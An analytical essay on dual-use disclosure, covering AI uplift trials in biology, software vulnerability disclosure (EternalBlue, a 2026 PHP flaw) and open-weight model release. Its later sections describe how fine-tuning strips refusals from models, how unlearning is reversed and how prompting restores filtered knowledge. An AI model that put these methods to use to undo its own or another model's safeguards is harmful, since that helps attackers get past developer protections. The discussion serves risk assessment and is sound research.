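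Four people in the AI group finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and succeeded about six days sooner on average. It also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

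This result is less reassuring than it seems. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real project, since participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process.

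AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and recent models alone 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). The novices may not have known which questions to ask or which answers to trust.

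*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, AI may be most useful to people who were already near the Goldilocks zone.

Other trials have been small or have given mixed results. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 exercise that found no significant benefit and an eight-person laboratory trial in 2025 that found no evidence of one. In another trial it covers, Claude Opus 4 produced a gain of 2.53 times and the smaller Sonnet 4 a gain of 1.70 times. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the results don't establish a single upward trend.

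A later analysis of the 2025 laboratory trial changed the explanation for its result. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on one task whose first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded, so poor hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work, so the success rate among people with a sound plan was 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, not 21 per cent.

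The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled badly written questions better. So part of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge in 2025 was a lack of good advice, which newer models can supply. The reanalysis can't show how many of the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, because some would have later made mistakes at the bench.

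Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the best reason to expect only a limited effect. Someone who has to complete seven steps in a row, each with an even chance of success, will finish about 0.8 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of success on two of those steps to 70 per cent would lift the total only to about 1.5 per cent.

But modest gains at every step compound. If all seven rose to 70 per cent, the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the chance of completing them all would be about 8 per cent, ten times the original figure. Their estimate is very uncertain, and it came from separate laboratory tasks, not the whole chain. Olvera's arithmetic also understates the chance of success because it allows only one try at each step. Participants in the trial could try as often as they liked, and a patient attacker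 could too.

Developers still rely heavily on tests of planning. Before releasing its Beam model in 2026, the AI company Reflection tested whether an early version gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the study was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it could not measure tacit knowledge because it involved no laboratory work. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

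## Published descriptions of software flaws compared with released attack tools

Computer security is a good field for comparing the publication of a weakness with the release of the means to exploit it, because someone who downloads a program that breaks into computers only has to run it, while a biologist who reads about an experiment still has to carry it out. It also offers better measurements than biology, because researchers can connect decoy computers to the internet and count the attacks on them.

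### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

A software flaw usually passes through these stages:

1. Somebody finds it.
2. The finder tells the program's maker in private, and they agree on a date until which both will keep quiet, known as an embargo.
3. The maker writes and tests a patch.
4. The maker publishes the patch, and the finder often publishes a description at about the same time.
5. Users install the patch.

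Until the fourth stage, users are exposed to anybody else who has found the flaw, and most of them don't know it. The longer the software's maker takes, the longer they remain exposed. After the fourth stage, users who are slow to update are still in danger, possibly more than before, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Fastly, a company that carries and protects web traffic, notes in its blog post *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that attackers routinely compare old and new versions of a program within hours of a release. Filters that block an attack can also reveal it, since anyone can test what they block.

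In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier recalls that researchers at first reported software flaws quietly, and companies often ignored the reports. Researchers then began announcing that flaws existed, without the details. Companies threatened to sue and called the flaws theoretical, so researchers published everything, sometimes including working attack code. Schneier credits this "full disclosure" with forcing companies to build the patching systems they have now. Researchers could then return to giving companies a month or two of private notice before publishing, but he thinks companies would go back to ignoring them without the threat of publication.

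In this account, publishing a flaw puts pressure on the software company rather than the attacker. Schneier wondered whether virologists could do something similar by working with vaccine developers before publishing. Readers of his blog objected that a software flaw has one obvious party who can repair it, while nobody can send out a patch for people. Shevlane and Dafoe saw a similar difficulty with AI misuse, which often exploits social habits.

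### Whether publicity speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested Schneier's claim about pressure by comparing how long vendors took to patch public flaws and secret ones. Disclosure made vendors that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

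The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes software makers patch faster. But a plot of raw patching times doesn't separate the effect of publicity from differences between the flaws. If finders report the worst flaws privately, makers will patch those quickly, and publicity will look less effective than it is. The statistical estimate deserves more weight, although it comes from a time when the industry had only recently begun to take patches seriously.

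### Whether publicity brings more attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, looked at attackers. Their model can be written, with simpler letters, as

profit = A × G × v × (1 − u) − F − c × A

where A is the number of attacks launched, G the gain from each success, v the share of computers that have the flaw, u the share of those that have installed a patch, F the cost of obtaining a working attack tool, and c the cost of each attack. Publishing a flaw can raise u, which discourages attackers, but it can also lower F and tell more attackers that the flaw exists.

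F can make a large difference, as a hypothetical example shows. An attacker can launch 10,000 attacks at one cent each, gains $1 from each success, and is targeting a flaw in 40 per cent of computers. If a working tool costs $1,000 to develop (F = $1,000), the attack stops being profitable once 72.5 per cent of the vulnerable computers are patched. If somebody publishes the tool for free (F = 0), the attack stays profitable until 97.5 per cent are patched.

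The researchers noted that the theory could not predict which effect would be larger, so they used records from 14 decoy computers to count attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. The records covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers then estimated how the number of attempts on each computer changed when a flaw became public or the software's maker patched it.

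| Event | Attempts per day, before-and-after comparison | Attempts per day, regression that ignores timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a flaw that has no patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patching a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Publishing a flaw and its patch together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

The two methods give different results for patching a flaw that is already public. When the researchers also allowed for the time since each event, such a patch sharply reduced attack attempts at first, though they gradually rose again later. Under both methods, publishing a secret flaw attracts attackers, even when a patch comes with it. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when the maker had supplied a patch and 40 days when it had not, which suggests that attackers were learning from the patches.

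These estimates are rough. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, and the true value of the 0.25 in the table could easily be zero. Decoys also attract crude, automated attacks and miss those aimed at a particular organisation. Keeping a flaw secret did not always prevent attacks. In 37 of the 153 cases where the researchers saw attacks, the attacks came before the flaw was published, by about eight months on average.

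The later *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed to a limited audience. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets. The total number of attacks did not change, according to a summary on the website for Temple University's course *MIS 9003*. Attackers were more active early on and then lost interest sooner. This supports the earlier finding on timing but is less alarming, because a defender who patches quickly might prefer a short burst of attacks to a long trickle.

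Both teams counted attempted attacks rather than successful break-ins. An attempt takes an attacker almost no effort, and one that fails against a patched computer does no harm. Attempts are still the right measure of deterrence, and by that measure publication did not deter attackers.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

A published description and patch of a flaw may draw attackers, but a finished attack tool can do much more damage. The NSA developed EternalBlue, a tool for attacking a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it of the tool's theft. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online.

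The WannaCry outbreak began on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. The program locked people's files, demanded payment and spread by itself between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that it had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. The health service's technology agency had told organisations in March and April to install the patch. In late June another destructive program, NotPetya, used the same leaked tool, more than three months after the patch.

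The timing alone doesn't prove that EternalBlue caused the outbreak, since the attackers might have managed without it. But the security company Symantec reported that the same group had used nearly identical versions of WannaCry in a few small attacks between February and April. Those versions lacked EternalBlue and spread by other means, such as stolen passwords. So a group with the motive and most of the software caused little damage until it got EternalBlue. In the formula, F had fallen to almost nothing while u was still far too low.

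The leak also shows that releasing a tool may add little to the benefits of a patch. The NSA lost its secret advantage over updated computers when the patch came out on 14 March. Publishing the tool a month later helped some defenders recognise attacks and perhaps frightened others into updating, but it also gave criminals and hostile governments a weapon that they had been unable to build or had not bothered to build.

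### Exposing an attacker's tools

Publishing an attack tool can also make it less useful to attackers who are already using it. In November 2018, US Cyber Command began posting samples of foreign malware to VirusTotal, a website where anyone can check a suspicious file against dozens of antivirus products. Outside researchers traced the first samples to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. Later batches came from North Korean and Iranian groups.

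The samples let antivirus companies update their products to detect the malware. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that publicity makes malware less effective for this reason. Security companies found that a sample posted in May 2019 belonged to a campaign still under way, so posting it could have helped at least some victims.

Nobody has published a count of attacks that the postings stopped, or shown that a rival government cancelled an operation because of them. Hackers can alter a program so that antivirus products no longer recognise it, which takes far less effort than finding a new flaw. They also learn from a posting that somebody has caught them. In a comparable exposure in February 2013, the American security company Mandiant published details of the tools and servers of a Chinese army hacking unit. The unit went quiet, but by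 May *The New York Times* was reporting that it had resumed its attacks with changed methods.

Cyber Command's postings still differ from the EternalBlue leak, because the malware's owner already had it and the main new recipients were the companies that could block it. Other attackers can learn something from a sample, but a recognisable copy of a program that antivirus products now block is of limited use to them.

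### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The largest recent test of disclosure concerned PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a developer at the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, noticed signs of a memory problem in 2024. Nobody had yet found a way to exploit it. Several possible fixes risked breaking other software, and the developers could not agree on one.

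In July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit. On 11 August it reported that an outsider could use a flaw to run commands on a web server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Other researchers soon found more ways to exploit it. AI models did much of the work, though accounts differ on how much. Wiz security researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) said that the attack required steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI had made such steps substantially easier. A consultant told ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that a person had decided where to look, building on a similar flaw from 2004.

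The PHP team planned to publish its patches on 22 October and gave them in advance to companies that distribute PHP. The secret lasted until two days before the date. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's timeline, in Greenwich time:

- At about 15:00 on 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, without technical details.
- At 19:30 the PHP team announced that it would release the patches a day early, at 14:00 on 21 October.
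- At about 20:00 Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- At 07:41 the next morning Chainguard, one of the companies with advance access, released repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time.

One of the people who spread the news apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted because he believed attacks had already begun, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*. The Foundation replied that the early release let attackers study the fix before most users could install it.

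Lorenc may have been right that somebody already knew about the flaws. Amazon later said that one of its decoys had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). Nobody knows how that attacker learned of them, and it is unclear whether the attempts Amazon saw before the release would have worked on a real website. The Foundation's director said she knew of no reported attacks before the patch.

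Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. Publication did give people a reason to act. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, as did the website where Australia's cyber security agency was publishing its advice about the flaws.

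Three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administrators had left their control pages open to the internet. Experts said the attack was much harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration. More break-ins have been reported since. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point's security devices from 30 October, some with destructive software. Suspected Chinese hackers also used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

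The patches, filters and closures probably helped keep the number of successes low, but nobody can separate their effect from the difficulty of the attack. They clearly did not stop people from trying. In the earlier formula for expected harm, defence seems to have kept s small while a rose sharply.

### Whether the usual waiting period still works

Many people who find software flaws give the makers 90 days before publishing them. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) argues that AI now finds flaws so quickly that this period has become pointless. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, which is good evidence that AI finds flaws quickly. When two honest teams find a flaw at the same time, a hostile team with similar tools may soon find it too.

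The risk of waiting to publish a flaw depends on how likely attackers are to find it in the meantime. If they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it on any day, the risk over 90 days is about 9 per cent. If the daily chance is one in a hundred, the risk is about 60 per cent, and waiting only two weeks would cut it to 13 per cent. Nobody has measured the daily chance for flaws that AI models can find.

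But a shorter deadline helps only if the maker can meet it. The PHP team treated the August report as its top priority and still took 71 days to release a patch. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Since July the security team had also dealt with more than a hundred reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If Calif had published after two weeks, every PHP website would have faced a public flaw with no patch.

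Secrecy also becomes harder to keep as more people need to prepare. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) describes the PHP team's sensible rule that it would release the patches early if details leaked or attacks began. Such a rule works only if the patches are ready by then. The PHP team could move its release forward by a day because the release was nearly finished.

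The time after the patch has changed more than the time before it. In the decoy data from 2002 and 2003, attackers took an average of 16 days to use a flaw that came with a patch. When researchers disclosed a flaw in the website software WordPress on 17 July 2026, attack tools appeared online within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026).

Users have not sped up their updates to match. Almost a week after the PHP release, only 11.2 million of the 43.7 million PHP services that reveal their version were running a repaired one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Updates surged for two days and then declined. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because some distributors repair PHP without changing its version number. But many owners had no easy update to install, since nearly three-quarters of PHP installations were running versions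 that the project no longer supported.

The length of the embargo hardly matters to those owners. They need a supported version, or a hosting company that updates it for them, before the next flaw becomes public. On 19 November the PHP team released patches for 18 more flaws. A security company had used AI models to find one of the critical ones.

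## Why releasing model weights transfers a capability

Someone who downloads a strong AI model's weights can do most of what its developer can do with it, within the limits of their money, skill and materials. Like the EternalBlue exploit, the weights are a finished tool. But EternalBlue had one use and stopped working on computers with Microsoft's patch, while a model's weights have many uses and the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

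### What a downloader gets

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The company had gathered and filtered a large amount of text, trained the models on it, and trained them further to work through problems and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloaded them got the result of this work without paying for it.

That person could then run the model privately. ChatGPT's users send their requests to OpenAI's computers, where the company can record them, block them or close the account. A downloaded model runs on its owner's machine, so OpenAI can't see what the owner asks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the American government can run gpt-oss on isolated classified networks without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. A criminal can also run it without OpenAI's oversight or agreement.

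The owner could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples chosen for a particular purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise patients' notes, and an attacker might do so to stop it refusing requests. Both could share the altered version. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier models. An attacker who finds one of these doesn't need to know how to remove the safeguards.

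OpenAI could delete its own download page, but not other people's copies. Because it would have no useful remedy after release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to marginal risk than OpenAI had in earlier releases. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do without it.

A research paper gives its readers much less than model weights do. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They assumed that even this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. A paper explaining how OpenAI built gpt-oss would not have changed that, but releasing the weights gave the attacker the model itself. Publishing weights therefore extends the Goldilocks zone to people who could not have built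 the model even with full instructions.

| | Paper about a model | Developer's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays to train a working model? | The reader | The developer | The developer |
| Can the user alter the model? | Only after building one | Only as far as the developer allows | Yes |
| Can the developer watch for misuse? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the developer cut the user off? | No | Yes | No |

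### What the downloader still needs

The largest models, such as Muse Spark Open, need expensive machines to run. A user who uses a hosting company instead gives up some privacy, and the host could notice what the user is doing and end the contract.

Skill also matters. Wallace and colleagues thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of their training data. They also tested gpt-oss on puzzles from professional hacking contests and estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts in private, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't. gpt-oss dates from 2025, and a stronger model would need fewer attempts.

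Releasing weights does least to remove the obstacle of getting physical materials. Someone making a virus still needs a laboratory and supplies, whereas someone breaking into computers needs little beyond the model and an internet connection. Released weights therefore come much closer to providing everything an attacker needs in computing than in biology.

### Ord's argument about the cost of running a model

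Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing to train it, or by using more to produce each answer (called inference), for example by letting the model reason for longer. The developer pays for training once, but whoever runs an open-weight model pays for inference every time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that open-weight models could become less important if most progress comes from inference. He considered a future in which training stays near the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or improves slowly. Users would then have to pay heavily to get strong results from a downloaded model, so Ord concluded that such models would be less valuable to them and also "less dangerous in terms of proliferation of dangerous capabilities."

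He suggested a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending:

effective scale = T + 0.7 × I

where T counts the tenfold increases in training computing and I the tenfold increases in inference. Suppose a developer trains a model with a hundredth of the computing that a rival used, so that T is lower by 2. To make up the difference, I has to rise by 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, which means using roughly 720 times as much computing for each answer. If an answer from the rival's model costs one cent to produce, an equally good answer from the cheaper model costs about $7.20.

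A fraud ring that needed a million answers would pay $7.2 million instead of $10,000, and would probably look for another method. Someone planning one serious attack might need only a thousand answers, which would cost $7,200 instead of $10. Ord's argument therefore applies much more strongly to mass misuse than to a single determined attacker.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) starts from the same trend and reaches the opposite conclusion. If extra inference lets a weaker model match a stronger one, it narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models. Attackers may then prefer downloading a model to tricking a closed one into ignoring its safeguards. Ord himself observed that somebody could use 100,000 times the usual computing on a few important tasks and get results like those of a much larger model.

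Extra inference doesn't always help, though. Ord noted that many methods reach a plateau. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer the same biology questions many times and took its most common answer to each, its scores didn't improve.

Developers can also run the inference themselves during training. DeepMind used a long search to find good moves for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and then trained the program's next version to pick such moves without searching. An AI company can similarly have one model reason at length and train another on its best answers. If the company then releases the second model, downloaders benefit from that reasoning without paying for it. Ord's argument applies only to the part of a model's ability that still requires each user to pay for inference.

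### A bomb design from public sources

With nuclear weapons, the means can be much harder to obtain than the knowledge. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California assigned David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. American analysts were worrying at the time about which country would build a bomb next. Robert Selden joined the two physicists in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

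The National Security Archive (2025) has reconstructed the "Nth Country Experiment" from heavily censored reports. The physicists could use published literature and unclassified help, such as time on the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reactions would give away an answer. They finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built the weapon, but James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

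A government with this design would still have needed nuclear material, and producing it was the main expense. The project's report estimated that a typical plant would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including several hundred salaries. According to the Archive, access to such material is still the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The experiment doesn't show that the knowledge was easy to acquire. All three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. Unlike the scientists of the Second World War, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Their report discussed possible security leaks in the laboratory and in the published literature, so they may have had more help than the rules intended. Because nobody had to build anything, the experiment did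 not test the practical skills that Frank thought blueprints could not convey.

The US government still treats the design knowledge as dangerous. When it released the reports, it even blacked out the list of public sources the physicists had read. The Archive has appealed some of the redactions but finds the principle hard to fault. A list that saves a weapons team months of searching is somewhat useful, even if every item on it is in a library.

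A paper about training an AI model is like the physics literature that Dobson and Selden read, because a reader must still pay for the expensive part. The weights are more like the finished nuclear material, except that a government must make all of its plutonium, while anyone can copy the weights at almost no cost.

### Atoms for Peace and weapons programmes

Governments have also shared nuclear equipment and materials. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became Atoms for Peace, under which the United States helped other countries with reactors, materials and training for civilian use. India used a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water to develop the nuclear device it tested in 1974.

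*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested whether civil nuclear help spread nuclear weapons, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to get the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists.

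Fuhrmann's doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), estimates the size of the effect in an earlier version of the analysis. Each further agreement raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by about 11 per cent, compared with similar countries. A long-standing rival raised it by 868 per cent, and a developed industry by 325 per cent.

The 11 per cent figure is less reliable than it sounds. Before adjusting for wealth, rivalries and other differences between countries, the thesis found that each agreement had an effect of under 2 per cent. After adjusting for them, the result was only weakly significant under one of the two sets of dates the thesis used for weapons programmes. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a government privately interested in a bomb has good reason to sign agreements. Countries that never built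 a bomb also received plenty of help. By 2000 Japan had signed 122 agreements, Italy 112 and Belgium 93.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller counted 28 countries that built or inherited nuclear power reactors and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, only five had begun an energy programme first. Only one, Argentina, already had a working power reactor, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

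Miller accepts that an energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that it also brings political restraints. A country with power reactors buys regularly from foreign companies, accepts inspections and gives intelligence agencies obvious places to watch. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because 31 countries run nuclear power stations and only twelve make fuel for the most common type of reactor. Governments that want to avoid this attention do better without an energy programme. Israel, Iraq and North Korea all made secret progress towards a bomb without one.

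Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, since Miller studied the effect of nuclear power stations and Fuhrmann counted every kind of nuclear help, including research reactors like the one Canada gave India. Their findings suggest that handing over equipment makes misuse easier, and that continued dependence on the supplier can discourage the recipient from misusing it.

Users of a closed AI model similarly depend on its developer, who can monitor them and cut off their access. People who download weights need no further supplies from the developer, and they have no equivalent of a reactor for inspectors to visit. So even if Miller is right about nuclear power, his reasons for optimism do not apply to released weights.

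### How well safeguards survive

A developer that can't monitor its users or cut off their access has to rely on the safeguards inside the model. The further training that lets a hospital adapt a model also lets an attacker undo its safety training. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests stayed about the same.

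Removing refusals can also be very cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to compromise the safety training of one of its closed models, with ten examples and less than $0.20. The paper concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place, since most commercial developers also let customers fine-tune their models.

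This is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can still bypass the safeguards on heavily protected closed models. But a company that sells fine-tuning can examine a customer's training examples, test the altered model and stop offering the service, and it can do none of this once it has released the weights.

OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the results with o3, a strong OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

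The training made a large difference on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, it was slightly better on one of OpenAI's biology tests, worse on the others, and roughly equal on a separate set from SecureBio.

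Training on hacking exercises barely changed hacking scores. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints. Most of the failures came from general problems, such as bad time management, which the training did little to fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model had not reached High capability in either field. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests, so the researchers judged the added risk to be small.

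OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it tested it more severely than other developers had tested theirs, and it published the study's weaknesses. The study used fairly little training data and basic tools, so a real attacker might do better. The researchers did not give rival open models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. The results also describe one model in August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and the researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

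They also warned against looking only at marginal risk. If every release were 3 per cent more capable than the best model already available, each would seem almost harmless, but after 24 releases the best open model would be twice as capable as the first.

A more ambitious approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals reveals nothing. Developers have tried to remove such knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these methods have tended to hide the knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best versions withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile training, where each step is one small adjustment to the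 weights.

Filtering the training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological hazards before training their models. The Singapore document reports that this made the models more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing material through fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. A light filter may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology text for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model without that cut.

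A tenfold increase in resistance is a big improvement over earlier methods, but fine-tuning is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering probably delays attackers mainly by making them find and prepare the missing text themselves. A state could do that easily, but an unskilled person might not know what to look for.

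Attackers can also get around filtering and unlearning without any training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, notes that a model that is good at learning from its instructions can use removed knowledge if someone puts it back in a prompt. Someone who has the right document can paste it in. Filtering therefore protects much better against people who rely on the model for the facts than against people who already have the facts and want help applying them.

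The newest ideas, including safeguards with mathematical guarantees, have not yet worked on models as large as the leading ones, according to the same framework. Developers are adopting some of the better-tested methods, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still hard to judge how well they would hold up against real attackers. Most developers don't report testing this. *Open Technical Problems* identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

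A determined attacker can still get past any of these safeguards with little money or effort. Spending another $50 on fine-tuning hardly changes C, the cost of an attack in Schaub's comparison. Having to prepare the missing data might raise C for people with little skill, and stopping them would help, since there are probably more of them.

### What outsiders learn from released weights

Releasing weights also produces some knowledge that is hard to get any other way. Outsiders can test what the model does without relying on the developer's account. They can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or retire a closed one. They can also look inside the model and alter it to find out how it works.

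Much of the evidence about safeguards comes from this kind of access. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, to help show that safety training is fragile. Others found that changing particular patterns in a model's internal calculations can undo unlearning, which they could not have discovered by questioning a chatbot. Developers of closed models can use these findings too, because their models probably share many of the weaknesses. OpenAI also needed its competitors' open-weight models to judge how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available.

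This benefit is a strong reason to release models whose misuse would do limited harm. It is also the part of a release most like publishing a paper, because defenders learn what to expect and where safeguards fail.

Researchers can publish a finding about a model without releasing the model, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows. Wallace and colleagues published their test scores, their general method and a list of its flaws, but not the detailed instructions for making gpt-oss more dangerous or the weights of the versions they had made.

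## Whether wide access to strong models deters attackers

Supporters of open release argue that it matters little if attackers can download model weights, because defenders can download the same weights, outnumber the attackers, and own more computers. If so, attackers who expect defenders to have equally good or better AI have less reason to attack.

### Dr. Evil and the large defenders

Elon Musk and Sam Altman made this argument in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would share its work. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower someone like Dr. Evil, the Austin Powers villain. Altman answered that most people are good and can together contain the rest, so "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI so much stronger than the others that nothing could counteract it. Slate Star Codex's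 *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprints the exchange. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible," which Bostrom (2017) quotes in a paper on openness in AI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, restated the argument in terms of computing power in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. TIME reported that he expected governments and large companies to use their own AI to police "less sophisticated actors" who misused open models. He thought this would work as long as everyone had "similar generations of models," because the defenders could run theirs on more computers.

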